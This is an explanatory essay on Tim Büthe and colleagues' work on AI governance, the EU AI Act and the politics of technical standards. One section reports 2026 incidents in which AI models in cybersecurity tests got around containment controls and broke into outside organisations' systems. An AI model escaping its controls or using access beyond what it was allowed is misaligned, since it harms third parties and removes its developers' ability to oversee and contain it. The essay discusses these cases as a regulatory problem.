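# Tim Büthe on the many actors and instruments that govern AI

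## The argument and where it comes from

AI governance means making rules that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Governments do part of this work through laws, national strategies and funding. Companies, engineering associations, international organisations and civil society groups also take part. In 2022 the political scientist Tim Büthe and four colleagues wrote an essay on who makes these rules and why AI is hard to govern. It introduces a special issue of the *Journal of European Public Policy*.

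Büthe has held the chair of international relations at the Technical University of Munich's school of politics since July 2016. He received his doctorate from Columbia University in 2002 and then taught at Duke University. The Hochschule für Politik der TU München (HfP-TUM), in *Prof. Dr. Tim Büthe*, says his main subjects include technical standards for industrial products, financial markets and food. His book with Walter Mattli, *New Global Rulers* (2011), is about the privatisation of regulation in the world economy and won the International Studies Association's best book award in 2013. His work on AI came later, and HfP-TUM, in *Research*, now lists the state and non-state governance of AI and digital platforms as one of the chair's main interests.

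The special issue grew in part out of a workshop in February 2020 on innovation, competition and public policy. Büthe, Djeffal and colleagues (2022), who introduce it in *Governing AI*, come from several fields. Christian Djeffal works on law and technology, Christoph Lütge on business ethics, and Sabine Maasen on the sociology of science, while Nora von Ingersleben-Seip was then a doctoral researcher in Büthe's field. The five articles they introduce cover the challenges AI poses in general, public opinion in five countries, national AI strategies, private ethical standards, and the regulation of self-driving cars in Britain and South Korea. The editors wanted to advance the social-scientific study of AI and to help governments approach it carefully rather than fearfully.

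Governance includes all deliberate rule-making that steers behaviour, whether or not a government does it. An instrument is the form a rule takes, such as a law, a strategy, a technical standard, a certificate or an ethics code. A standard is an explicit specification, for instance of how to test a system. Furendal's *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance* describes technical standards as operational documents that specify requirements and guidelines. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or a contract requires it.

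Büthe and colleagues suggest legally binding ("hard") rules for critical decisions and applications, and nonbinding ("soft") rules, such as ethics codes, for the rest. To help distinguish these cases, they point to the "criticality pyramid" of Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which ranks AI applications from those with no potential for harm to those with an untenable potential for it.

### From a loose definition to many rule-makers

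The argument starts with the term "artificial intelligence", which John McCarthy and his co-authors coined in a 1955 grant application and never really defined. Büthe and colleagues see an advantage in this, because the term could expand to cover new techniques. But the vagueness causes problems for lawmakers. Many policy instruments define AI only partially or not at all, so people cannot be sure whether a measure applies to them, and some will go to court to find out. In 2022 even the committees of the European Parliament disagreed about what AI was.

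This disagreement matters in practice because the definition decides whom a rule binds. The European Commission proposed the AI Act, now the EU's main law on AI, in April 2021. While the draft was under negotiation, representatives of German works councils (the elected bodies that represent employees inside a firm) told Büthe that employer associations were trying to narrow its definition of AI. Under the narrower wording, an employer's duty to be transparent and the employees' right to a say would have covered only the machine-learning components of a system and not the other algorithms around them, even in software that helps decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss. This account comes from one side of the dispute, in conversations and emails not for attribution, so it is weak evidence of what the employers intended.

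The authors define an AI system as one that gathers inputs from its surroundings, uses algorithms to relate them to stored data, and carries out tasks with some autonomy, meaning without constant human intervention. They add that such systems can support or even improve on human decisions, but only in well-specified tasks, "at least at this point of technological development". That last qualification was wise, because by 2026 the EU was enforcing rules for general-purpose models, which the European Commission, in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, describes as able to perform many different tasks.

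After the definition, Büthe and colleagues turn to what in AI needs governing, starting with data. AI generally works better the more data it has, so rules about who may see and share data matter a great deal. The public interest sometimes calls for more access, since detailed medical histories and genetic information could speed up treatments for rare diseases. In other cases it calls for less, as when a lender's system for estimating the risk of default could perpetuate old inequities by drawing on an applicant's sex, age or neighbourhood.

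AI also learns partly on its own. It is good at finding the best solution to a problem, but somebody has to decide what "best" means, and that choice usually trades one value against another. A government could leave this choice to a machine, for example by letting it infer people's preferences from their behaviour. But deciding to do so is a more basic moral decision, which the authors think people should not leave to machines.

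AI is mostly used in combination with other things, such as robotic exoskeletons, chatbots, social media moderation and factory equipment. The dangers of a chatbot have little in common with those of an exoskeleton. A rule about privacy or fairness may suit both, but a rule about how a powered joint must fail safely suits only the exoskeleton. The authors conclude that AI needs both general rules and rules for particular applications. Ideally the rules and the technology would adjust to each other as they develop. But Mark Nitzberg and John Zysman, who wrote the opening article of the special issue, doubt that there is time for this, because early choices tend to become hard to reverse.

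Governments, companies, private-sector bodies, civil society organisations, academics and mixed groups of these have put forward many proposals for governing AI, ranging from norms and guidelines to binding law. The essay cites a count by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, which had identified 1,459 AI-related policy measures among its member states by 2021. The count is now dated. Because it includes funding programmes as well as regulations, it is better evidence of how active governments were than of how many rules a company had to obey.

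### What the essay claims and what readers may add

The essay compares governing AI to "herding cats", an English idiom for trying to organise people who will not be led. The cats are the AI systems, not the rule-makers listed above. Büthe and colleagues argue that new technology is always a moving target for regulators, but that AI moves by itself because it learns and adapts, at speeds that increasingly exceed human capacity. Regulators are therefore trying to govern something with "a (more or less prominent) mind of its own".

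The same reasoning makes them doubtful about "explainable AI", the effort to build systems whose workings people can understand. Researchers can sometimes reconstruct, with considerable effort, how a system reached a decision, but predicting its next decision is harder. Many algorithms search for a solution in ways that may produce different results each time, and a system that keeps taking in new data may change its answer when the data change only slightly. A person also couldn't follow every step in real time without giving up the speed that made the system worth using. The authors compare AI with the water supply, which most citizens rely on without understanding it because experts maintain it and somebody is accountable for failures. They think people may one day accept AI on similar terms, and call for research into when that would be justified.

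The word "fragmented" can mislead in a similar way. Büthe and colleagues use it to describe technology and data in the digital world. If countries keep their data within their borders, systems that learn from different national data may give different answers to the same question. Countries can also use censorship to produce this result deliberately. Rivalry among the great powers could split the digital world into two or three blocs. The essay does not offer a theory of fragmented governance, which would explain why institutions with overlapping powers arise or what happens when their rules conflict.

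Others do write about governance in those terms. IEAI (2026), the Munich institute for AI ethics whose founding director was Lütge, helped organize a roundtable in May 2026 on "AI Governance in a Fragmented Landscape". *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) describes a "patchwork" with overlapping demands from standards bodies, industry consortia and governments.

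The 2022 essay contains only part of Schiff's patchwork. It states that many kinds of actors make rules, with many instruments and at several levels, and that genuinely global governance is absent. It also reports, from one of the five articles, that companies at first backed private ethics initiatives partly to keep government rules away, which is a kind of competition. With so many independent rule-makers, it is reasonable to infer that the rules regularly cover the same conduct, contradict each other or let firms pick the most lenient. But a long list does not establish this, since the OECD's count can include a research grant in Finland and a safety law in Japan that never overlap or conflict.

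The authors decline to draw firm conclusions because the five articles differ too much in subject and method to support a ranking of ways to govern AI. They offer a research agenda instead.

### Governing what people do with AI

Büthe and colleagues end the agenda by suggesting that governance focus on how people and organisations use AI, and punish abuses. Most work on the subject, including most of the special issue, treats AI as a technology to govern. They argue that governance aims to get better outcomes and avoid bad ones, and that steering the technology is at most a means to that end.

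Their example is health data. An analyst with AI and enough medical records can estimate how likely a particular person is to fall ill. An employer could use the estimate to turn that person down for a job, and an insurer could use it to refuse cover. Many countries therefore restrict or forbid gathering, combining and analysing such data. But these restrictions also slow personalised medicine and the search for treatments for rare diseases, and they make it harder to spot an epidemic early. The authors suggest that it might be better to loosen the restrictions on data and tools and prohibit the harmful acts directly. The law would bar insurers from denying cover on health grounds and employers from discriminating on those grounds. The state would enforce both bans vigorously, perhaps with subsidies for high-risk patients.

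This approach is attractive because a rule such as a ban on refusing insurance to sick people does not go out of date when somebody invents a better algorithm, and regulators can enforce it without understanding the algorithm. It also suits a technology that can both harm and help, since AI is used for surveillance and in tools that protect people from it. Some dangers also come more from users' conduct than from the software. The authors recall that after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, the United States required new tankers calling at its ports to have double hulls. Shipping companies or their captains then sailed faster and took more risks, which cancelled most of the benefit. The authors fear that people who rely on AI advice will grow careless in the same way.

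The ban's effect depends heavily on enforcement, however. A patient whose records have already spread has to trust that every future insurer and employer will obey the ban and that somebody will catch those who do not. Restricting the data protects the patient before anyone can misuse them.

The proposal could also increase the number of rule-makers. In the health example, one authority would handle the insurance ban, another the employment ban and a third the subsidies. Cars, schools and banks would each add their own authorities, and a company selling one model in all these sectors would have to answer to every authority. The authors do not discuss this problem. However, most of these authorities already exist, and a ban on health discrimination applies whether the insurer used AI or a paper questionnaire. Regulating uses could therefore require fewer new rules specifically for AI, even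 if more authorities have to apply the rules.

A more serious difficulty, exposed by events in 2026, is that some harm arises before there is any product to use or abuse. In July, during internal cybersecurity tests, AI models at OpenAI got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model that it never intended to release, and describes "dangerous actions that no human directed".

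Anthropic then reviewed about 141,000 of its own test runs and reported, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. The models had instructions to break into a simulated target and had been told they had no internet access, but by mistake they did have it. Anthropic therefore regards its case as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the model's fit with what its makers intend.

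A rule that punishes abuse applies only if there is an abuser, and neither case has an obvious one. The companies were testing their models, partly to make them safer. The cases fit the authors' image of herding cats better than they fit the authors' proposal. If AI is hard to govern because of what it does by itself, rules about what people do with it can cover only part of the problem.

The EU has taken a different route from the one the essay recommends. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce duties on providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission includes loss of control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. These duties apply regardless of how a model is used.

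Even so, the law may not cover the two cases. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) found it unclear how the provision applies when a model gets out of a test that was meant to be contained. The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the law, replied, "That is not enough for legal certainty." He thinks the risk begins once the technology exists, whether or not the public can use it.

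So far, enforcement has consisted only of requests for information. In October the AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In early December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies. The regulators had also started late. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the Parliament, complained to The Next Web in July that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

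Büthe and his co-authors could best reply that testing is itself a use of AI. A company that sets a model to break into computers is using AI, with foreseeable risks to outsiders, and a regulator can make rules for that activity as it would for any other hazardous one. The Commission's suggestion about internal use tends to support this reply. Anthropic draws a compatible lesson, writing that test environments increasingly need the same security standard as any other system its models run in. That rule governs conduct, so a company can follow it without settling what AI is.

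The reply works, but it changes the proposal. A duty to contain tests applies before anyone has come to harm, and its strictness has to depend on what the model can do, so the regulator must still look closely at the technology. The essay is compatible with this change, because Büthe and colleagues offer the focus on uses as a direction for research, concede that it has its own challenges, and hold throughout that AI needs both general and specific rules. On that reading, rules for uses would cover the insurer and the employer, and rules for developers would cover the model that gets out of the laboratory.

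## What each kind of rule-maker does

### National governments

Many governments began with a national AI strategy, a document that lists what the state intends to fund, regulate and organise. A strategy binds nobody outside the government, and the next government can drop it, but it shows what role a state sees for itself before it has passed any law. Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster (2022), in *Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence*, compared the strategies of 22 countries and the EU. They and a team of research assistants read every document and coded 1,829 measures by type, or about 80 per strategy.

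They sorted the strategies into four types by how strongly the state intervenes and whether it mainly wants to promote AI or control the risks. An "entrepreneurial" state intervenes to promote AI, mostly with public money. A "regulatory" state intervenes to contain risks with laws and oversight bodies. A "market-oriented" state leaves innovation to companies and supports them with incentives and light rules. A "self-regulation-promoting" state leaves industry to control risks through its own codes of conduct and quality seals. They scored each strategy between 0 and 1 for how closely its mix of measures fitted each type.

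Most strategies fitted more than one type, and certain types tended to occur together. Ten of the 23, including China's, Germany's and South Korea's, were both entrepreneurial and regulatory. Market-oriented strategies, such as those of Russia and the United States, usually relied on self-regulation as well. The 2022 essay reports these two camps. The larger camp planned both to promote AI and to regulate it, which counts against the common idea that a government must choose between the two. About a fifth of all measures also dealt with public responsibility, such as protecting rights or consulting the people affected, and that share depended little on a state's type.

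The scores are less useful for judging how strictly a country regulates, because the method counts measures without weighing them. "Direct regulation" also includes changes to immigration law that attract skilled workers, which don't restrain AI systems. Austria's strategy had only 10 measures, so a single one could shift its profile substantially. Hungary's had 135, more than South Korea's 114, although South Korea was far ahead in digital technology. Public investment accounted for 816 measures, while laws and other hard regulation accounted for 158, so these documents are mostly spending plans. The EU scored just 0.51 as a regulatory state, which Djeffal and colleagues call an unstable fit, but it later passed what Stockreiter (2025), in *The “Governance Turn” in EU Digital Policy*, calls the world's first comprehensive AI law.

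### The European Union

The AI Act binds companies directly. The Commission drafted it, and the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments meet, negotiated and adopted it. The law entered into force on 1 August 2024, though most of its duties start later. It covers providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them in their work. The law sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act*.

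| Level of risk | Examples | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work, "nudifier" apps | Bans the use |
| High | Recruitment, loans, diagnosis of disease, self-driving cars | Requires testing, transparency and human supervision |
| Limited | Chatbots, AI-generated content | Requires providers to inform users |
| Minimal | Spam filters, video games | Imposes no duties |

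An adviser at Amnesty International told Stockreiter that about 80% of the AI systems in the EU fall into the two lower levels. The law's effect therefore depends mostly on its duties for high-risk systems, which do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, such as recruitment software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The regulation cites delays with both the technical standards and the national authorities.

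The delay does more than postpone the new requirements, because the law exempts systems already on sale. If a company has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline, it may keep selling the same model without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. Companies therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline.

General-purpose models do not fit the four levels, since the same model can filter spam and rank job applicants. Legislators added separate duties for them after OpenAI released GPT-3 and GPT-4. According to Stockreiter, every provider must comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the law identifies partly by how much computation their training used, must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

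The Commission alone supervises these models. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission can now evaluate them, restrict their access to the EU market and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The July amendment also widened the AI Office's sole authority over finished AI systems to cover most cases in which companies in the same group make both the system and its underlying model. For those systems, the Office can demand information, inspect premises and make a company's promises binding.

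Stockreiter doubts that all this is enough. After 16 interviews with officials, experts and civil society representatives, she argues that the law relies too much on tools from the EU's internal market, including companies' assessments of their own products. She thinks these tools are poorly suited to ethical and social harms and leave technology companies a lot of discretion. She worked mostly from the text of early 2024, before anyone had enforced it, so her argument is a forecast. The Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic are the first real test of that forecast, but they concern general-purpose models, and the high-risk rules can't be tested before December 2027.

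### International bodies

The OECD adopted principles on AI in 2019, and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. Member governments agreed on both texts. These are soft rules, and neither organisation can fine a government or a company that ignores them.

UNESCO advertised its recommendation as the first global agreement on AI ethics. Büthe and colleagues object that the United States had not signed it, and they attribute its limited impact to the absence of such a major AI power. That explains only part of it, because an American signature would not have made the text binding. They also raise the more basic question of whether international governance can achieve much without governments to enforce it. They expect meaningful agreements only among small groups of countries, since governments want very different things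 from AI. Technical experts cooperate more readily, and those from the United States and China work on standards together even while their governments compete.

If countries can't agree on a single set of global rules, they can still try to make their different rules work together. Nitzberg and Zysman (2023), in *Algorithms, data, and platforms*, recommend this more modest goal, which they call interoperability. Büthe and colleagues describe one form it might take, in which rival blocs share technical infrastructure but have very different applications and content on it. Nitzberg and Zysman write that even limited agreements of this sort have become harder to reach since Russia invaded Ukraine.

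### Platform firms

Companies also make rules without writing a standard or joining a committee. Nitzberg and Zysman argue that the dominant digital platforms set the rules for data and algorithms unless governments specifically regulate them. Platforms generate much of the data that AI tools need and often control other parts of the technology. If nearly every shop in a country sells through one online marketplace, that marketplace's policy on customer data applies to nearly all of them. The result is a de facto standard, a specification that becomes the rule because most of the market uses it.

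A platform's de facto standard can constrain businesses more than an ethics code does, because a business that rejects the standard may lose its customers. The platform does not have to consult those businesses or the public, and its priorities may differ from theirs. Nitzberg and Zysman therefore want governments to regulate the platform firms above all, to regain some democratic control over AI. Their article also describes platforms getting a rule they wanted through a public vote. In 2020 Californians approved Proposition 22, which Uber, Lyft and DoorDash had created and backed. It let such companies keep treating their drivers and couriers as independent contractors.

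The argument is convincing where one platform dominates and is hard to leave. It applies less clearly to companies that sell access to general-purpose models, because a customer who dislikes one developer's terms can often switch to another. It would apply more clearly if those models came bundled with an operating system or search engine that most people already use.

### Private ethics standards

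A private ethics standard sets out how to build or use AI responsibly, and a certificate confirms that an organisation has met it. Companies and civil society groups write these standards, which bind only organisations that sign up or whose customers insist on them. In their article for the special issue, Auld, Casovan and colleagues ask what the companies and groups that write such standards want from the state. They describe three pathways, each a simplified type.

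On the "oppose and fend off" pathway, companies write their own rules to keep governments from doing so. This preserves their autonomy, and membership of a respectable scheme protects their reputation. Civil society groups can also take this pathway, because it lets them put pressure on companies directly, without going through slow official procedures that may favour business.

"Engage and push" means bringing a private standard to governments, hoping they will turn it into public policy. Companies gain from this because a government can hold their competitors to the same rules. It also suits a technology that crosses borders, since governments can act together globally. On the "lead and inspire" pathway, private groups try to change people's ideas of what regulation can do, and their standards serve as blueprints for later reforms. Büthe and colleagues note that Auld and his co-authors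 saw little evidence of this in AI so far.

Auld and colleagues conclude that "engage and push" now dominates, and that early standards may gain a lasting advantage as others build on them. One example is the Responsible AI Institute, which gathered experts to develop a certification programme alongside a World Economic Forum alliance and takes part in the work of international standards bodies. Another is the Toronto Declaration, in which Amnesty International and Access Now called on governments and companies to address AI's risks together.

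Two of the four authors worked at this institute, one of them as its executive director, so their own employer followed the strategy they described as dominant. They may still be right, and evidence from elsewhere points the same way. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business organisation, argues in *AI governance and standards* (2025) that regulation can benefit from citing standards. That argument closely matches "engage and push", though one policy paper is not enough to establish how common the approach is.

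This pattern may not last. Auld and colleagues expect growing demands for regulation to lead some companies to resist the state again, particularly if they think the rules are costly and ineffective. A conspicuous AI failure could draw attention to private alternatives. Industries and countries may also write their own versions of a global standard that does not suit them. The RAI Institute reports that many organisations it works with already want industry-specific rules.

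Mueller and Yoo (2026), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, defend private standards as the most promising "second-best" approach when ideal governance is unattainable. In its summary of their article, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) concedes that such standards are not binding and that industry can capture them, meaning that firms get to shape the rules that apply to them. Mueller and Yoo think careful design and government support can manage both problems. Critics worry more about who takes part. *From technology to democracy* warns that governance through ethics tools may favour experts and companies over public deliberation, even when those tools are part of a law such as the AI Act.

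### Ethics principles and the criticality pyramid

Ethics principles are easier to issue than standards, and companies, research institutes and public bodies have all issued them. Büthe and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Anna Jobin and co-authors that found near-global agreement on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. Agreement is easy at this level because the list leaves conflicts between principles unresolved. For example, a hospital that wants to explain how its diagnostic software reached a result may have to reveal something about other patients, and the list does not specify whether transparency or privacy should give way.

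When the essay appeared, most major companies that develop or use AI had made only vague ethical commitments. Google, Microsoft and Daimler were among the few exceptions. Startups were even less likely to build ethical principles into their work, because they have to survive the next few months and the rewards of ethical conduct come later. A large technology firm can make better conduct a condition of sharing data with a startup. But the startup may then have to hand over valuable information of its own, which could weaken competition.

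Büthe and colleagues want principles turned into concrete rules, beginning with well-established uses of AI. For self-driving cars, regulators would have to decide when somebody may override the system and what counts as a "safe condition" for the vehicle. Büthe and colleagues say manufacturers often welcome binding rules like these because they remove doubt about what is allowed.

Büthe and his co-authors do not want binding law for every application, so they point to Germany's 2019 criticality pyramid, which ranks uses of AI by their potential for harm. The AI Act also ranks uses this way, but it specifies what each level requires. The co-authors leave open where soft rules should end and hard rules begin, and call for criteria to decide it.

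Those criteria will always be contested, because moving an application down one risk level can remove most of its maker's duties. For example, the EU's July 2026 amendment narrowed the definition of a "safety component", one of the grounds for classifying an application as high-risk. A component that only assists users or makes a product more efficient no longer counts as performing a safety function, but it can still be a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property.

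### How the rules relate to one another

The essay lists these rule-makers but does not classify how their rules relate. The rules can rely on one another, leave gaps, duplicate one another or conflict, and the evidence for these relations varies a good deal.

The AI Act's reliance on technical standards is the best-documented case. The European Commission calls standards "voluntary, but decisive for legal certainty", since companies use them to work out what to do and authorities use them to work out what to check. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their deadline of August 2025, and the EU then postponed its binding rules on high-risk AI. The amending law gives the delay in the voluntary standards as a reason.

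There is also good evidence of a gap in enforcement. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce most of the AI Act within each country, received their powers on 2 August 2026. But Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out that enforcement can start in practice only once a country has set up its authority. Until then, no national regulator can act against a company there that breaks a rule already in force.

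The EU has identified duplication in its own laws. A high-risk AI product that connects to a network may have to meet cybersecurity requirements under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. Where those requirements overlap, the EU treats compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act as compliance with the AI Act. For AI in machinery, it has gone further and moved most of the requirements into machinery law. By August 2027 the Commission must also specify where other product laws protect people well enough to replace parts of the AI Act. The high-risk duties have not started, so the duplication has had little practical effect so far.

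The evidence is weakest for conflict between rules. GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, describes a stark divide at the 2025 AI summit in Paris, where American officials put national security and economic growth ahead of the human-rights approach that the EU favours. Those are differing priorities, whereas two rules conflict in the stricter sense only when a company cannot obey both. A developer can meet the EU's testing requirements and still sell the same product in the United States. If such a conflict arose, it would be harder to remove than the overlaps inside the EU, because no legislature has authority over both the EU and the United States.

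## When rule-makers share one forum and when they compete

Countries with no common legislature can end up with the same technical rules if their companies and experts write those rules in one forum. In earlier work on product standards, which specify features such as the size, function or labelling of manufactured goods, Büthe and Walter Mattli asked who gets their way when everybody has to use the same forum. Their theory is older than any AI standard, so applying it to AI requires inference.

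### Four ways to set a standard

Büthe and Mattli's 2010 handbook chapter, *Standards for global markets*, describes four ways of setting standards. They differ in whether the body that writes the standard is public or private, and in whether it has competitors.

A government agency with sole authority over a subject can write the specification itself, with outside input, and impose it through regulation or public purchasing. When several public agencies write rival specifications, producers choose between them. They may build everything to the specification of the agency that controls the most attractive market, because making two versions costs more. Private companies can compete in much the same way. Microsoft Windows and the Blu-ray disc became de facto standards by winning in the market.

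The remaining possibility is cooperation in a focal institution, a single private organisation that nearly everyone accepts as the legitimate place to set standards. For manufactured goods, Büthe and Mattli identify the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) as focal institutions. Together, the two produced about 80% of all international product standards. Each has one member body per country, and in most rich countries that body is private. World Trade Organization rules strengthen the position of ISO and IEC by requiring governments to base technical regulations on international standards whenever possible.

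A company that dislikes one of several competing specifications can support another. When a single focal institution sets the specification, the company has no alternative to support, so it has to win the argument inside the committee.

### Why a shared forum favours some countries

An ISO or IEC standard starts as a proposal and passes through several drafts. All national members can then comment during an "enquiry", and a vote follows. The committees decide the scope and basic principles early and the details later. They return to an earlier stage only if the members reject the draft outright. Consensus means that no member maintains an objection backed by technical reasons, so it does not require unanimity.

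This procedure favors companies that hear of a proposal early, while the main choices are still open. It also favors countries that present a single position. Committees try hard to accommodate each national member's objections, but they can't do much for a delegation whose companies contradict one another.

European countries usually have a single national standards body, organised in levels much like ISO and IEC. Its job is to inform companies and combine their views into one national standard, and it can do the same for an international standard. The regional bodies CEN and CENELEC also let national bodies agree on a European position beforehand. The United States has several dozen large standards organisations and several hundred specialised ones, including some 300 trade associations. They compete and earn part of their income from selling their standards, so they tend to share news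 of international projects only with their own members.

Büthe and Mattli call the fit between domestic and international institutions "institutional complementarity". A good fit may be accidental, since a country may have organised its standards body long before international standards mattered much.

Two older theories predict different outcomes. If state power decided the outcome, American and European companies should do about equally well, because the two sides are economically and politically well matched. If standard-setting were a scientific search for the best solution, as the sociologists Thomas Loya and John Boli argued, neither side should systematically lose.

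### The survey of 2001 and 2002

To test their explanation, Büthe and Mattli surveyed standards managers and experts at companies in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Britain. The companies made chemicals, rubber and plastics, medical devices, petroleum products, or iron and steel. They received 1,385 responses, and the response rate of 32% was about twice the usual rate for business surveys.

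| Answer | US firms | European firms |
|---|---|---|
| Expect standards to be set increasingly at international level | 87% | 95% |
| Think standards should be set first and foremost at that level | 52% | 93% |
| Typically know of a new international standard by the enquiry stage | Under 70% | 83% |
| Often ask their national standards body for help | 3% | 16% |

The companies largely agreed about where standard-setting was going, but American companies were far less happy about it. Since Americans might simply dislike international organisations, Büthe and Mattli also looked at what companies did. After they allowed for differences such as export orientation and firm size, a European company was almost 7 percentage points more likely than an American one to take part "often" in setting international standards. American companies also found more often that the first proposal for a new standard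 differed from their current practice. They did not make up for this by lobbying, since most of them rarely asked their government for help.

In *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy*, a Regulatory Review summary of their 2011 book, Büthe and Mattli report that the positions are reversed in financial accounting standards. There, American institutions spread information early and produce a single position, European ones do not, and American interests tend to prevail. A general American dislike of international bodies would not explain this reversal.

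The evidence is still limited, because companies reported on their own influence and about two-thirds of those contacted did not answer. None of the five industries surveyed was software, no Chinese company took part, and the survey was done some 15 years before ISO and IEC began their work on AI. The results are a reason to look for a European advantage in AI standards, but they cannot establish that one exists.

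### Whether AI has a focal institution

The closest candidate for a shared forum is SC 42, the AI subcommittee that ISO and IEC run together. In their June 2026 article *European standardization in flux*, Hennessy and Mügge counted 51 participating members, including the American and Chinese standards bodies, and 82 AI standards published or in development by November 2025. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* calls the ISO/IEC work the most prominent international effort.

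SC 42 is one of several bodies that write AI standards, however. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, writes standards that sometimes compete with those of ISO and IEC and sometimes complement them. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the IEEE is moving faster on some aspects. Hennessy and Mügge write that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, produces more AI standards than the bodies they studied. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC have a joint AI committee, JTC 21, with more than 1,000 experts and 40 standards published or under way. The telecommunications body ETSI has another 56, mostly on networks and cybersecurity.

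Organisations working in the same field do not necessarily compete. CEN and CENELEC can adopt international standards under agreements with ISO and IEC, and about 20 of SC 42's projects overlap with JTC 21's work programme. Clingendael, a Dutch institute for international relations, notes that ISO and similar bodies often adopt standards from organisations such as IEEE. SC 42 is therefore central to AI standards, but its position is more contested than the theory assumes.

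If the theory holds for AI, Europeans should have an advantage in SC 42, where national bodies vote. Their advantage should be smaller in IEEE, where individuals vote, so a well-prepared national position matters little. An American company that expects to lose in SC 42 could also take its proposal to IEEE. Testing these inferences would require surveying AI companies as Büthe and Mattli surveyed manufacturers.

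Büthe has since considered whether the standardisation and governance of digital technologies are becoming less global, in *De-Globalisierung in der Standardisierung und Governance digitaler Technologien?* (2022), a chapter in a German volume on de-globalisation.

### Why experts cooperate where governments do not

Institutional complementarity helps explain whose version of a standard wins, but not why rivals agree to write one together. Büthe's co-author von Ingersleben-Seip addresses this in *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting* (2023). She tries to explain why cooperation between American and Chinese experts on technical standards does not extend to their governments or to ethical standards.

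Her answer has three parts: the actors, who are the organisation's members; the issues, which are the subjects it works on; and the games, which are the strategic situations its members face. Suppose engineers from two rival countries need their systems to exchange data. Each side may prefer its own format, but both lose without a common one. But if two governments disagree about police use of facial recognition, either may prefer no agreement to the other's rule.

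Von Ingersleben-Seip finds support for all three factors in what she calls a preliminary empirical analysis. The factors are hard to separate, though, because they tend to occur together. In technical bodies, experts discuss technical subjects, while in international organisations, governments discuss values. If cooperation is easier in the technical bodies, either the members or the subject could be the reason.

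Ethical questions that come before technical committees could help show whether agreement depends more on a committee's membership or on its subject. The AI Standards Hub points out that ISO, IEC and IEEE are working on AI ethics in forums that foreign policy makers generally cannot enter or lack the expertise to take part in. Both SC 42 and JTC 21 have projects on bias in AI systems. Hennessy and Mügge observe that how much bias is acceptable is an ethical question that technical expertise cannot answer. If American and Chinese experts agree on it anyway, that would suggest that membership matters more than subject. But they might agree only on how to measure bias and leave others to decide how much is acceptable.

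### The Commission's hold on European standards

Büthe and Mattli found that states played little part in setting international product standards. But the European Commission plays a large part in the standards for the AI Act, known as harmonised standards. It requests them from CEN and CENELEC and reviews the results. A standard that passes is referenced in the EU's *Official Journal*, and authorities then presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers.

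Hennessy and Mügge describe hard and soft ways the Commission can influence the organisations that write standards. EU law gives CEN, CENELEC and ETSI the exclusive right to write harmonised standards, and legislators could take that right away. In 2022, legislators reserved decisions on requested standards for the national standards bodies, after the Commission complained that some multinationals had too many votes, particularly in ETSI. The Commission also helps to fund all three organisations. Its softer methods include promoting ideas such as "trustworthy AI", which later appeared in the work of ISO and the OECD.

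The EU has a much weaker hold on ISO and IEC than on CEN and CENELEC. ISO and IEC existed before the EU recognised them and could carry on without that recognition, although they would lose some credibility. European trade union, environmental and small-business groups have a right to take part in CEN and CENELEC committees, but some ISO and IEC committees have turned them away.

Hennessy and Mügge rely partly on ten off-the-record interviews, which other researchers cannot check. But the European Commission has confirmed much of their account in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It reported that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, and that about a dozen had reviewed every draft standard in February 2025. They found problems with the level of technical detail and how the standards fitted together. The Commission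 maintains that its officials advise on the law and do not draft the standards.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained that a few large companies dominate the work. The Commission responded by citing a questionnaire from the committee's own inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. But the Commission conceded that it has no official statistics and cannot see who employs the experts. Even a reliable headcount could understate the influence of a company that pays people to attend every meeting.

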